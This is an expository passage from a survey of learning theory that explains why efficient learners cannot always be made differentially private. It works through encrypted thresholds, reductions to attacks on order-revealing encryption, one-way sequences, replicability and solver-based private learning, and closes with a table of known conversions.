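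In order-revealing encryption, a key generator produces a secret key and public parameters. The holder of the secret key can encrypt numbers between 1 and N and decrypt the results. Anyone with the public parameters can compare two ciphertexts (encrypted numbers) and find out which one encrypts the larger number.

Security means that the ciphertexts reveal nothing else. An adversary writes down two increasing lists of numbers of the same length,

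m₁ < m₂ < … < m_q and m′₁ < m′₂ < … < m′_q.

A challenger tosses a coin to choose one of the two lists, encrypts it, and gives the adversary the public parameters and the ciphertexts. The scheme is secure if no polynomial-time adversary can guess which list was encrypted with probability more than negligibly above 1/2, where "negligibly" means by an amount that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial. Comparing the ciphertexts does not help the adversary, because both lists are in increasing order.

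In the class of encrypted thresholds, each example consists of public parameters and a ciphertext. Each function in the class is defined by a cut-off t and the string r of coin tosses that the key generator used. It labels an example 1 if r produces those parameters and the ciphertext decrypts to a number of at most t, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows r and t can evaluate the function quickly.

A learner that knows neither can still compare the positive examples with one another and keep c*, the ciphertext of the largest number. It outputs a short program that labels a new ciphertext 1 if the parameters match and the hidden number is no larger than the one in c*. If the learner saw no positive example, it outputs the constant function 0. The analysis is the same as for ordinary thresholds, so 60 examples are again enough for 5 per cent error and a 5 per cent chance of failure.

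A PAC learner must work for every distribution, including one that produces malformed ciphertexts. Comparison therefore has to agree with decryption on every possible string, but the existing schemes guaranteed this only for properly made ciphertexts. To fix this, Bun and Zhandry attach to each ciphertext a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof, a string that shows the ciphertext is well formed and reveals nothing more. The proof system must ensure that proofs of false statements don't exist, not just that they are hard to find, because the distribution may contain strings that no efficient algorithm could find.

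A private learner with unlimited time can learn this class from polynomially many examples. It can recover the public parameters bit by bit from noisy averages over the positive examples, try all secret keys until one fits, and find the cut-off by binary search on the decrypted numbers. This takes polynomially many statistical queries, whereas learning parities takes exponentially many.

### From a private learner to an attack on the encryption

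In their 2024 paper on online learning, Bun and colleagues simplified the proof that no fast private learner exists. Suppose one exists with α = β = 1/4. We fix the cut-off t = N/2 and train the learner on encryptions of n random numbers. In sorted order, these numbers divide the line into n + 1 gaps. For a hypothesis h, let p_i be the probability that h assigns label 1 to a fresh encryption of a random number from gap i.

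**Accuracy.** If all the p_i were within less than 1/4 of some common value p, the chance of a correct label would be below

½·(p + ¼) + ½·(1 − p + ¼) = ¾.

A hypothesis with error at most 1/4 must therefore have two gaps whose values differ by at least 1/2. These gaps are at most n steps apart, so some pair of neighbouring gaps must differ in value by at least 1/(2n). The learner outputs such a hypothesis with probability at least 3/4, so the values of the gaps on either side of a randomly chosen example differ by at least 1/(2n) with probability at least 3/(4n).

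Suppose N = 100 and t = 50, and the five training examples encrypt 12, 31, 47, 68 and 90. The labels are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The non-private learner compares every new ciphertext with the encryption of 47. If we replace that example with an encryption of 1, the learner uses the encryption of 31 instead:

| Training data | 2–11 | 13–30 | 32–46 | 48–67 | 69–89 | 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
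| All five examples | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 47 replaced by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries are the values p_i. The second hypothesis is still accurate enough, since it mislabels only the 19 numbers from 32 to 50. But it no longer distinguishes between the gaps on either side of 47.

**Privacy.** A private learner cannot change its behaviour this much. "The hypothesis treats the two gaps around example i differently" describes a set of possible outputs, so the definition of privacy applies to it. After we replace example i, the learner still produces such a hypothesis with probability at least

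e^(−ε)·(3/(4n) − δ),

averaged over i. For ε = 1 and δ = 1/(4n), this is about 0.18/n. The learner would therefore sometimes separate the numbers just below 47 from those just above it, although no training example lies between them.

**The attack.** An adversary can use this ability to win the security game. In the example, it submits these two lists:

- 1, 12, 31, 35, 42, 68, 90
- 1, 12, 31, 40, 60, 68, 90

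The fourth and fifth numbers are test numbers, which come from the same gap in the first list and from different gaps in the second. (The adversary tosses a coin to decide which gap supplies the pair in the first list, so the pair could also be 52 and 61.) The adversary receives seven ciphertexts and sets the fourth and fifth aside. It labels the other five, which it can do because it chose the numbers, and trains the learner on them. It then applies the resulting hypothesis to the two test ciphertexts. If they get the same label, it guesses the first list, and otherwise the second.

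Let p and q be the probabilities that the hypothesis assigns the label 1 in the lower and the upper gap. Averaging over the two lists, the adversary is right with probability

½ + ½·(p − q)².

If p = 1 and q = 0, the adversary always wins. If p and q differ by only 0.1, the smallest difference that the accuracy step guarantees for five examples, it wins 50.5 per cent of the time. Its chance of winning never falls below one half, so runs in which the learner fails do not offset its gains from other runs. The attack needs two test numbers to ensure this. With only one, a hypothesis with p < q would lead the adversary to the wrong guess and could cancel those gains.

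For n examples, the adversary picks i at random and wins with probability at least 1/2 + 0.023/n³. Since n is polynomial, the margin over 1/2 is too large for a secure scheme, so the fast private learner cannot exist. The argument is asymptotic and gives no practical attack, because the guaranteed margin for n = 1,000 is only about 2 in 10^11.

### Which learners the proof rules out

The proof applies to both proper and improper learners, since the attack only has to run the hypothesis on two ciphertexts. It covers pure privacy and approximate privacy with δ up to 1/(4n). Any fixed ε will do, even a value such as 10 that offers people little protection, because ε enters only through the factor e^(−ε). Bun and Zhandry's original proof also allows δ to be a constant fraction of 1/n, and it rules out weak learners too, whose error is below 1/2 by only an inverse polynomial.

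The limit on δ is correct up to a constant factor. A learner can pick six of the n examples at random and apply the non-private rule to them. It has error at most 1/4 with probability at least 3/4, runs fast, and satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 6/n. (The closing theorem of Bun and colleagues prints δ = 1/4, but their proof gives 1/(4n), and a variant of this simple learner contradicts the larger value.)

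Bun and Zhandry's longer proof shows more directly what a fast learner reveals about its examples. Someone with the secret key can estimate the values p_i for a published hypothesis by testing it on fresh encryptions, then look for an example at which they drop. If the hypothesis is accurate, this procedure almost always identifies an example, and almost never one that the learner did not receive. This resembles traitor tracing, which content producers use to find out which customer's key was used to build a pirate decoder.

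### How safe are the assumptions?

Order-revealing encryption with these properties requires much more than ordinary encryption. In 2015 the known constructions used either program obfuscation or multilinear maps, and cryptanalysts have since broken several of the proposed multilinear maps. Bun and colleagues give a newer construction for a more general kind of encryption, of which the order-revealing kind is a special case. It assumes three things:

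1. Functional encryption exists for all polynomial-size circuits. In such a scheme, a special key lets its holder compute one chosen function of the encrypted data and learn nothing else.
2. Some function is computable in exponential time but requires exponentially large circuits, even nondeterministic ones. This assumption serves to remove rare decryption errors.
3. Zero-knowledge proofs of the kind described above exist for all problems in NP. Cryptographers can build them from bilinear maps, which are an established tool.

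The first assumption is by far the strongest. It is roughly equivalent to indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that if two equally long programs compute the same function, nobody can tell their rewritten versions apart. Obfuscation of this kind rested on ad hoc proposals for years, until Jain, Lin and Sahai derived it in 2021 from more conventional assumptions about bilinear groups, linear equations with small random errors, and a special type of pseudorandom generator.

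In February 2024, Bun and colleagues described the assumptions as "strong, but reasonable". At the end of 2026 the separation is still conditional, and a proof that functional encryption is secure would also prove P ≠ NP. A large quantum computer would break the assumption about bilinear groups, so in this form the separation applies only to learners that run on ordinary computers. If someone found an attack on one of the ingredients, the proof would no longer support the separation, but the attack alone would not give a private learner, which would need some way to recover useful information about the hidden numbers.

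### What follows from one-way functions?

The existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. It implies that some class is easy to learn but hard to learn privately, if the learner must describe its hypothesis in a prescribed form. Bun and Zhandry construct such a class using digital signatures, based on an idea of Nissim's.

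Each example consists of a verification key, a message and a signature. Each function in the class has a particular key v and labels an example 1 if the example contains v and the signature is valid under v. The learner must describe the function by returning any valid triple with key v. A non-private learner can return a positive example from its data. A private learner can't do this without exposing somebody's record, so it would have to produce a new valid triple, which means forging a signature. Signatures that resist this kind of forgery exist if one-way functions exist.

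The difficulty disappears if the learner may choose the form of its output. All positive examples carry the same key v, so the learner can use a private histogram to publish v once the data contain enough of them. It can then output the program "check the signature under v", which makes no mistakes.

Bun and colleagues leave open whether weaker assumptions suffice to show that private learning is hard for learners with unrestricted output. Some practical schemes for comparing encrypted numbers need only one-way functions and bilinear maps, but they reveal more than the numbers' order. If they reveal the distances between numbers precisely enough, a private learner could exploit that information.

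Another possibility would be to base a separation on NP-hardness. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) recalls an old observation that cryptographic assumptions make learning hard for a typical target, although a lower bound for PAC learning needs only one hard target. The paper proves lower bounds for non-private learning from NP-hardness alone by limiting both the number of examples and the running time. Georgiev and Hopkins's theorem on parities also combines NP-hardness with a limit on the sample, but parities can still be learned efficiently with privacy, so the theorem does not give a separation like the one for encrypted thresholds.

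### Is the class too artificial to matter?

Encrypted thresholds are an artificial class, and they are hard to learn privately only because of the encryption. The theorem applies to a learner without the secret key. A hospital that holds the key can decrypt its records and run one of the fast private learners for ordinary thresholds, which need only about log* N examples.

Such a learner might arise in practice. Cryptographers developed order-revealing encryption so that a server could answer range queries on a database it cannot read, and others have proposed training classifiers on encrypted data in the cloud. In that setting, a cloud service could find an accurate threshold without seeing any patient's blood pressure, but the classifier it returned would depend heavily on individual patients. Bun and Zhandry conclude that hiding the data from whoever trains the classifier may conflict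 with hiding the participants from whoever sees the result.

The objection is also weaker against the original question, which was about all classes. One counterexample, even a contrived one, rules out any method that turns every efficient learner into an efficient private one. A successful conversion has to use something specific about the class or the learner, as the conversion for statistical query learners does.

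The theorem provides little evidence either way about natural classes. Bun and Zhandry describe statistical queries and Gaussian elimination as essentially the only known methods for efficient PAC learning, and both have private versions. A natural class that is easy to learn but hard to learn privately would probably need a different kind of learner, perhaps one that builds its hypothesis around particular examples, as the learner for encrypted thresholds does. Support vector machines do this too, but the halfspaces they learn also have a fast learner that works with averages.

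## Can efficient online learners be converted into efficient private ones, or the reverse?

Encrypted thresholds rule out any fast, general method for turning ordinary PAC learners into private ones. An efficient online learner is a better starting point because it makes at most polynomially many mistakes on any sequence of examples, even one that an adversary chooses to mislead it. It also spends polynomial time on each prediction.

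Converting efficient online learners into efficient private ones looked plausible because the same classes are learnable in both models. Moran and Yan showed that about L·log L examples are enough to learn privately what an online learner can learn with L mistakes. Bun and colleagues also noted, in their 2024 paper on the question, that several online techniques have private versions with little overhead.

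Without privacy, the conversion is simple and fast. Take an online learner that makes at most M mistakes and changes its hypothesis only after a mistake. We show it random examples and stop as soon as one hypothesis has labelled s of them in a row correctly. A hypothesis with error above α gets that far with probability at most e^(−αs), and the learner goes through at most M + 1 hypotheses. The probability of returning a bad one is therefore at most β if

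s ≥ ln((M + 1)/β)/α,

and the procedure uses at most (M + 1)·s examples. Binary search on a line of 2^64 − 1 points has M = 64, so 9,360 examples are enough for 5 per cent error and a 5 per cent chance of failure.

The output is not private, because it depends entirely on the few examples that caused mistakes. For example, binary search ends with a cut-off halfway between two training examples, and replacing either example moves the cut-off.

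### From private learners to online ones

Neel, Roth and Wu asked about the opposite direction, whether every efficient private learner yields an efficient online one. Gonen, Hazan and Moran (2019), in *Private Learning Implies Online Learning*, gave a conversion for learners with pure privacy. Suppose such a learner, with ε = 0.1, needs n₀ examples to reach error 1/4 at least half the time. To predict over T rounds, the online learner works as follows:

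1. Run the private learner about 5.5·e^(0.1·n₀) times on a dummy dataset, and keep the resulting functions as a list of "experts".
2. Give every expert the weight 1. In each round, draw an expert with probability proportional to its weight, copy its prediction, and then shrink the weight of every expert that was wrong by a constant factor.
3. Prepare T independent copies of steps 1 and 2, train all of them on every example, and use the prediction of copy t in round t.
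4. Combine about ln T learners of this kind by majority vote, training the later ones mainly on examples that the earlier ones got wrong.

Step 1 reuses the dummy-data argument behind the lower bound in terms of the representation dimension. For any fixed distribution, the list contains a function with error at most 1/4 with probability at least 15/16. If the adversary fixes its sequence in advance, we can apply this to the uniform distribution over the T rounds. With the same probability, some expert then errs in at most a quarter of the rounds.

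With the weights in step 2, the learner makes on average at most √(2T·ln E) more mistakes than the best of the E experts. For large T, its error rate is therefore not much above 1/4 + 1/16, or about 31 per cent, which is clearly better than guessing.

An adversary that watches the predictions could work out which experts are on the list and pick examples that they all get wrong. Step 3 prevents this because the adversary chooses the example for round t before seeing anything of copy t. Step 4, an online form of boosting, reduces the expected number of mistakes to order n₀·ln T.

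The number of mistakes grows linearly with n₀, but the number of experts grows exponentially. There are about 122,000 experts when n₀ = 100 and about 10^44 when n₀ = 1,000. The conversion therefore takes polynomial time only if n₀ grows no faster than log b. Point functions meet this condition because they have an efficient, purely private learner whose sample size does not depend on b.

Gonen and colleagues call their reduction efficient because they treat n₀ as a constant. Treating it this way fits a model in which a single infinite class covers strings of every length and the sample size cannot depend on the length. Bun (2020), in *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning*, proved that no infinite class has an efficient, purely private learner in that model.

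For point functions, the proof starts with any finite collection of hypotheses. There are two strings x and y such that no hypothesis in the collection labels x with 1 and y with 0. If the target is the point function for x, and half the data are x and half are y, an accurate learner must output a hypothesis outside the collection. By group privacy, it must then do so with at least some fixed probability on every other dataset too. The collection can contain all hypotheses up to any chosen length, so the expected length of the output is infinite.

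The reduction is therefore useful for classes on strings of fixed length b that need at most about log b examples. It also requires labels that fit some function in the class. Gonen and colleagues point out that halfspaces with a margin have an efficient, purely private learner in the realizable setting, but that under certain average-case hardness assumptions, no efficient online learner exists for the same class with arbitrary labels. They leave open whether an efficient agnostic private learner would give an efficient agnostic online one.

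### Sequences that run only forwards

Bun also showed that the conversion cannot be efficient for all purely private learners if one-way functions exist. The counterexample is a class that Blum devised in 1990 to separate online learning from PAC learning. It is built mainly from a one-way sequence, a long list of strings in which the later strings are easy to compute from any given one but the earlier strings are not.

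Blum's construction uses Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's tree of pseudorandom values. In outline, we put a secret seed of about √b bits at the root of a binary tree with about 2^√b leaves. A pseudorandom generator expands each node's seed into two seeds, one for each child. The seed at leaf i determines a secret bit y_i. The string σ_i consists of the seeds of all nodes that branch off to the right of the path from the root to leaf i.

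In a tree with eight leaves, σ_3 consists of the seeds of the two nodes that branch off to the right of the path to leaf 3, which are leaf 4 and the node above leaves 5 to 8. Anyone who has σ_3 can compute y_4 to y_8 and σ_4 to σ_8, but no polynomial-time algorithm can predict y_3 from σ_3 noticeably better than by guessing.

Each function in the class has its own secret seed. An example is a pair (i, σ), labeled 1 exactly when σ = σ_i and y_i = 1. The class has only about 2^√b functions, so the halving algorithm would make at most about √b mistakes, but it would have to keep track of every function.

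An adversary can defeat every fast online learner by presenting the sequence backwards, starting with the last leaf. When the learner receives (i, σ_i), the examples from earlier rounds don't help, because it could have computed them all from σ_i. Predicting the label is therefore as hard as predicting y_i from σ_i alone, and the learner is wrong about half the time. Bun's proof rules out even fast learners that are allowed poly(b)·T^(1−η) mistakes in T rounds, for some η > 0.

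A PAC learner has an easier task because its examples arrive in random order. It can take the positive example with the lowest index and compute everything after it. Like the rule that returns the largest positive example for thresholds, this exposes one person's record. Bun's private learner avoids the problem in four steps:

1. Count the positive examples with added noise, and output the constant function 0 if there are too few.
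2. Privately choose an index j such that some of the positive examples, but not many, have an index of at most j.
3. Compute σ_j and y_j from each of these examples, and use a private histogram to publish the most frequent result.
4. Output a program that labels everything before j with 0 and uses σ_j and y_j to label the rest.

Publishing σ_j is safe because, on data from a single target, all the examples in step 3 lead to the same string. No single record determines it. The learner runs in polynomial time, satisfies pure privacy and needs on the order of

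(√b + log(1/β))/(αε)

examples. This does not contradict the reduction of Gonen and colleagues, which would turn this learner into an online learner with a list of experts exponential in √b.

Under approximate privacy, the same method needs only about (log* b)^1.5 examples when the accuracy and privacy parameters are fixed. So a sample of order log b guarantees an efficient conversion to online learning under pure privacy, but even a much smaller sample doesn't guarantee one under approximate privacy.

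### Why encrypted thresholds do not settle the other direction

Encrypted thresholds are the natural candidate for a class that separates online from private learning, but they do not give a separation. They are hard to learn privately, as such a class must be, but efficient online learners cannot learn them either. Binary search requires knowing roughly where a new number lies between the largest positive and the smallest negative example, and order-revealing encryption hides this.

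Suppose the cut-off is N/2. In each round the adversary tosses a coin and presents either the smallest unused positive example or the largest unused negative one. With N = 100, the sequence might begin 1, 100, 99, 2, 98. Every new number lies above all earlier positive examples and below all earlier negative ones, so the learner can't infer its label from its position in the order. An efficient learner is wrong about half the time for any polynomial number of rounds.

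The encryption therefore has to reveal something about distances, but not too much. If it revealed exact distances, or even approximate ones, an efficient private learner could use them to run the exponential mechanism. Bun and colleagues found a suitable middle course. For any three numbers x < y < z, their scheme reveals the order and whether

⌊log₂(y − x)⌋ < ⌊log₂(z − y)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A learner can compare two rounded logarithms in this way but never sees their values.

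### Binary search without seeing the numbers

The online learner predicts 0 until its first mistake, which reveals the correct public parameters. After that, it stores the largest positive example and the smallest negative one. When a new number lies between them, the learner uses the revealed comparison to check which of the two is closer. It predicts 1 if the positive example is closer and 0 otherwise.

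Suppose the cut-off is 47 and the learner knows that 1 is positive and 100 is negative. The rounded logarithm of the range's length is 6. An adversary can then force five mistakes:

| New number | Rounded log of distance to positive end | Rounded log of distance to negative end | Prediction | True label | New range | Rounded log of its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40–100 | 5 |
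| 52 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 40–52 | 3 |
| 46 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 46–52 | 2 |
| 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 46–48 | 1 |
| 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 47–48 | 0 |

The value in the last column falls with every mistake. This follows from what Bun and colleagues call the bisection property, which says that if a point splits a range in two, at least one part has a smaller rounded logarithm than the whole. Otherwise, if the range had rounded logarithm p, both parts would have length at least 2^p and the range would have length at least 2^(p+1), which contradicts the definition of p. A wrong prediction leaves the part that was no larger than the other in the comparison, so the learner makes at most log₂N + 4 mistakes.

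### Why private learning stays hard

The proof for plain encrypted thresholds turns a fast private learner into an attack on the encryption. The attacker removes one training example x_i and submits two lists of numbers that differ only in test numbers near x_i. Telling the lists apart breaks the encryption only if both produce the same revealed information. This is easy to arrange when the encryption reveals only the order of the numbers, but harder when it also reveals comparisons of distances.

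Suppose the neighbours of x_i in the training data are 500 and 510, and the test numbers lie between them. A training number of 300 causes no trouble, because its distance to any test number is between 200 and 210, so the rounded logarithm is always 7. A training number of 250 is a problem, because its distance is 255 to 505 and 257 to 507, and the rounded logarithms of these distances are 7 and 8. If 100 is also in the data, its distance to 250 is 150, which has rounded logarithm 7, so the scheme reveals that 7 < 8 when the test number is 507 but not when it is 505.

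The attacker therefore also deletes every training number that is very near x_i or whose distance from x_i is close to a power of two. Bun and colleagues show that, with high probability, this deletes at most about 50·(ln n)² of n random training numbers, a property they call log-invariance. For a million examples the bound is about 9,500, or just under 1 per cent of the data.

Group privacy then replaces the single-record step of the original proof. If ε is at most 1/(50·(ln n)²), deleting that many records reduces the probability of a useful hypothesis by only a constant factor, and the attack still succeeds with an inverse-polynomial advantage. This rules out learners with very small ε. It also rules out learners with ε = 1, for δ up to 1/(4n), because running such a learner on a random subsample of a larger dataset gives a much smaller ε.

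The result needs an encryption scheme that reveals the order and these comparisons of distances but nothing else. Bun and colleagues build one from the strong assumptions described earlier: functional encryption, a lower bound on circuit size, and zero-knowledge proofs. Under these assumptions, computing Littlestone dimensions cannot be the only obstacle to a fast general conversion, because a method that avoided computing them would also fail on this class.

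Both separations use classes built from cryptography, and familiar classes such as conjunctions and parities show no such gap. An online learner can learn conjunctions with at most k + 1 mistakes by striking out violated conditions, and parities with at most k mistakes by using linear algebra. Both classes also have efficient private learners. Bun and colleagues ask whether some rich family of efficient online learners can be converted into efficient private ones by a single method.

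### Replicable learners

An efficient replicable learner can be converted into an approximately differentially private one with little overhead. *Stability is Stable* (Bun et al., 2023) describes a conversion in the other direction, which roughly squares the number of examples and may take exponential time.

The slow step is correlated sampling, which uses shared random bits to help two runs draw the same output from similar distributions. Both runs read the same random list of pairs, each consisting of a possible output and a height between 0 and 1. Each run returns the first output whose height is below the probability of that output under the run's distribution. If the two distributions are close, the runs usually stop at the same pair. But with 2^b possible outputs, a run reads 2^b pairs on average.

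An obstacle of this kind is unavoidable if there is a public-key encryption scheme that lets anyone with the public key check whether a ciphertext is valid and rerandomise it, turning it into a fresh random encryption of the same bit. The task is to read n encryptions of one unknown bit and output any encryption of that bit.

A private algorithm discards invalid ciphertexts, adds 1/ε encryptions each of 0 and 1, picks one ciphertext at random and rerandomises it. Replacing one record changes the probability of either bit by a factor of at most 1 + ε, so the algorithm satisfies pure privacy. With ε = 0.1 and 200 records, it outputs the wrong bit only if it picks one of the ten added encryptions of that bit, which happens with probability 10/220, or about 4.5 per cent.

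An efficient replicable algorithm for this task would break the encryption. An eavesdropper could decrypt a ciphertext c by making one dataset from rerandomised copies of c and another from rerandomised encryptions of 0, running the algorithm on both with the same random bits, and checking whether the outputs agree. If c encrypts 0, both datasets come from the same distribution, so the outputs usually agree. If c encrypts 1, correct outputs must differ. The eavesdropper's advantage is at least 1 − 2β − ϱ, where β is the allowed probability that a run's output is incorrect and ϱ is the allowed probability that two runs disagree.

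Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 encryption scheme has the required properties. It encrypts 0 as a random square modulo a product of two secret primes, and 1 as a suitable non-square. Multiplying a ciphertext by a random square rerandomises it. The scheme is secure if the two kinds of number are hard to tell apart.

Kalavasis and colleagues restate this separation as one between learners for a concept class, assuming only one-way functions. The original theorem concerns a general statistical task and assumes rerandomisable public-key encryption. It shows that one-way functions are necessary for any such separation, because correlated sampling would be fast if none existed. Noivirt and colleagues list whether they are also sufficient as an open problem.

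Efficient replicable learning does not imply efficient online learning either. Kalavasis and colleagues give a polynomial-time replicable learner for one-way sequences, which uses shared random bits to choose the same low index in both runs. They also ask whether efficient online learners can be made replicable. Under the assumptions of the 2024 separation, they cannot in general, because an efficient replicable learner for the distance-revealing class would yield an efficient private one.

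In the following table, "no efficient conversion" means that some class or task has an efficient algorithm of the first kind but none of the second.

| From | To | Result | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Non-private PAC | Efficient conversion | None | Littlestone |
| Online | Approximately private | Conversion with about L·log L examples, no efficiency guarantee | None | Moran and Yan |
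| Online | Approximately private | No efficient conversion | Functional encryption, circuit lower bound, zero-knowledge proofs | Bun and colleagues, 2024 |
| Online | Replicable | No efficient conversion | Same as the row above | Combines Bun and colleagues, 2024, with Bun and colleagues, 2023 |
| Purely private | Online | Conversion, efficient if about log b examples suffice | None | Gonen and colleagues |
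| Purely private | Online | No efficient conversion | One-way functions | Bun |
| Replicable | Online | No efficient conversion | One-way functions | Kalavasis and colleagues |
| Statistical query | Purely private | Efficient conversion | None | Blum and colleagues |
| Statistical query | Replicable | Efficient conversion | None | Impagliazzo and colleagues |
| Replicable | Approximately private | Efficient conversion | None | Bun and colleagues, 2023 |
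| Approximately private | Replicable | Conversion with roughly n² examples, possibly exponential time | Finitely many outputs | Bun and colleagues, 2023 |
| Purely private | Replicable | No efficient conversion for general statistical tasks | Rerandomisable public-key encryption | Bun and colleagues, 2023 |
| Purely private | Replicable | Conversion for PAC learners, time exponential in representation dimension | None | Kalavasis and colleagues |
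| Replicable | Purely private | No efficient conversion that preserves the dependence on β | RP ≠ NP | Noivirt and colleagues |
| Purely private or replicable | Statistical query | No efficient conversion, because of parities | None | Kearns; Noivirt and colleagues |

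## Do optimisation solvers, public data or a weaker goal remove the obstacle?

Most of the fast private learners described so far depend on the structure of one class. Researchers have looked for more general methods by relaxing the problem. They assume a solver that finds the best-fitting function in H, let the learner see some public examples, or ask only for predictions on given points rather than a classifier.

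### Perturbing a solver's input

Finding the conjunction with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, but integer-programming software often solves such problems on real data. In *How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy*, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) therefore assume access to a solver and count each call to it as one step. The solver takes weighted, labelled points and returns the function in H whose mistakes have the smallest total weight.

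Running the solver on the raw data would not be private. One remedy is to add independent noise to every function's score and return the function with the lowest noisy score. The exponential mechanism is equivalent to this with a particular noise distribution. But this method needs one random number per function. Neel and colleagues instead add noise to the data, using a separator set, which is a list of points z₁, …, z_m such that any two functions in H label at least one of them differently. For parities over k bits, the k strings with a single 1 form a separator set, because the label of the i-th string is the i-th secret bit. For conjunctions without negated variables, the k strings with a single 0 form one.

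The algorithm adds each z_i to the data once, with label 0 and a random weight η_i, and publishes the solver's answer. The solver then minimises

(number of mistakes of h) + Σ η_i·h(z_i).

Suppose the m weights η_i have a Laplace distribution of scale 2m/ε and the solver returns h. If one example is replaced, the solver still returns h provided we subtract 2 from η_i wherever h(z_i) = 1 and add 2 wherever h(z_i) = 0. This is because replacing the example improves another hypothesis's score relative to h by at most 2, while the shift in the weights worsens it by 2 for every separator point on which the two hypotheses disagree, and there is at least one such point. The shift changes the density of each weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/m), so it changes the joint density of all m weights by a factor of at most e^ε.

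(Neel and colleagues use scale m/ε, but their proof allows for the change in only one of the two scores. If neighbours differ by a replacement, that scale gives a guarantee of 2ε. Block, Bun and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Differentially Private Learning with Public Data*, use the doubled scale.)

With probability at least 1 − β, no weight is larger than (2m/ε)·ln(m/β) in absolute value. The training error of the output therefore exceeds the lowest possible by at most

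2m²·ln(m/β)/(εn).

For parities over 100 bits with ε = 1 and β = 0.05, keeping this below 5 per cent takes about 3 million examples, while the exponential mechanism needs about 2,900. Gaussian weights reduce m² to m^1.5 but provide only approximate differential privacy.

Block and Shetty (2025), in *Small Loss Bounds for Online Learning Separated Function Classes*, do better when the functions in H differ on many of the added points. Let ρ² be the smallest fraction of the points on which two different functions disagree. With Gaussian noise and a single solver call, they need on the order of

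(v + log(1/β))/α² + (v + √(log(1/δ)·log(1/β)))/(αερ²)

examples. Any two parities disagree on exactly half of all strings. A union bound shows that on 600 random strings of 100 bits, every two parities disagree on at least a quarter of the strings, except with probability 0.4 per cent. So ρ² is a constant, and the sample size is close to what learning takes without privacy.

Conjunctions are less favourable. The AND of all k variables differs from the AND that omits variable i on only one string, and this string is different for each i. So for any choice of points, there is at least one i for which the two conjunctions disagree on at most a 1/k fraction of them. The table gives the order of the privacy term, omitting the factor 1/(αε) and logarithms.

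| Method | In general | Parities | Conjunctions without negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential mechanism | log\|H\| | k | k |
| Neel and colleagues, Laplace weights | m² | k² | k² |
| Neel and colleagues, Gaussian weights | m^1.5 | k^1.5 | k^1.5 |
| Block and Shetty | v/ρ² | k | k² |

The condition is restrictive for thresholds on a line of N points. Two neighbouring thresholds differ at a single point, so a separator set must contain all N points, and ρ² is at most 1/N. Both methods are therefore impractical when N is 2^64, although thresholds have their own fast private learner.

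In *Oracle Efficient Private Non-Convex Optimization*, Neel, Roth and colleagues (2019) avoid separator sets by adding noise to the parameters. A weight vector w describes each function, and the solver minimises the number of mistakes minus the inner product of w with a random Gaussian vector. The privacy proof requires that shifting the noise in the direction of the output vector favours that vector over every other. This works only if all the vectors have the same length, so the method first adds a coordinate that places them all on a sphere. The method also requires any two permitted vectors to be at least τ apart. For halfspaces whose weights are multiples of τ, the error bound is of order √k/(τ²εn), compared with k^1.5/(τ^1.5·εn) for the separator method. The new bound is better when τ exceeds about 1/k².

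They tested the method on census records, predicting whether a person earns over $50,000. With 15,682 records and 23 features, the method, run with an integer-programming solver, was substantially more accurate than private logistic regression, which minimises a convex substitute for the number of mistakes. They found the method difficult to run with more than 30 features.

The existence of a solver is a stronger assumption than the existence of a fast learner, because a solver has to find the exact optimum on every dataset, including those with contradictory labels. For parities, this is the NP-hard problem in Håstad's theorem. For encrypted thresholds, a solver would remove the difficulty by breaking the encryption. Every function in that class includes the coin tosses that generated the secret key, and the solver would return a function that fits the data well.

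### When the solver fails

If a solver occasionally returns a poor answer, the user can measure the loss of accuracy on test data, but no such test can establish privacy. The proof above assumes that the solver finds the exact minimum. A solver that runs out of time only when one patient's record is present reveals that the record is in the data.

Some solvers, including branch-and-bound methods for integer programs, either certify that their answer is optimal or report failure. Repeating the algorithm until it succeeds still isn't private, because the failure rate may differ between neighbouring datasets and distort the distribution of the answers. Neel and colleagues give a repair for solvers of this kind:

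1. Split the data at random into about ln(2/δ)/ε parts.
2. Run the private learner ln(K/δ)/δ times on each part, where K is the number of parts. A part passes if the solver never reports failure.
3. Count the passing parts with added noise, and stop if there are too few.
4. Publish a random output from a random passing part.

One record can decide whether its own part passes, so step 4 is safe only if the learner's output probabilities are similar on every part. Neel and colleagues ensure this by running the learner with a privacy parameter of roughly one over the square root of each part's size. With high probability, the learner's chances of producing any given set of outputs on two parts then differ by a factor of at most e².

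The guarantee now holds however the solver fails, as long as it never certifies a wrong answer. But this takes a huge amount of computation and data. For ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, step 2 takes nearly 17 million runs on each of about 15 parts, before counting the theorem's constants. The tiny privacy parameter also roughly squares the sample size. In the example of parities over 100 bits, each part would need about 10^15 examples to meet the error bound.

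### What a solver cannot replace

Neel and colleagues also prove a limit on private methods that add noise to every function's score, independently of the data, and return the exact minimiser of the noisy scores. For some finite classes, any such method that runs in time polynomial in n and log|H|, not counting the solver's own work, must add noise as large as a fixed power of |H|. If the noise were small, running the private learner afresh in every round of online learning would give an online learner that contradicts a lower bound of Hazan and Koren, who show that solver-based online learning can require time of order √|H|, up to logarithmic factors. In particular, no fast solver-based procedure can sample from the exponential mechanism for every class.

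Replacing the Littlestone dimensions that the Standard Optimal Algorithm computes with calls to a solver can make the number of mistakes exponential in L. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls in Online and Transductive Online Learning*, study online learners that have no description of H and can only call a solver. Earlier algorithms make 2^(O(L)) mistakes in this setting, whereas a learner that knows H makes L. Kozachinskiy and Steifer had shown that deterministic learners must make on the order of 3^L mistakes if the solver only returns functions consistent with examples already seen. Attias and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 2^L even for randomised learners whose solver accepts any labelled points and returns the best fit. For L = 20, these bounds are about 3.5 billion and 1 million mistakes, compared with 20 for a learner that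 knows H.

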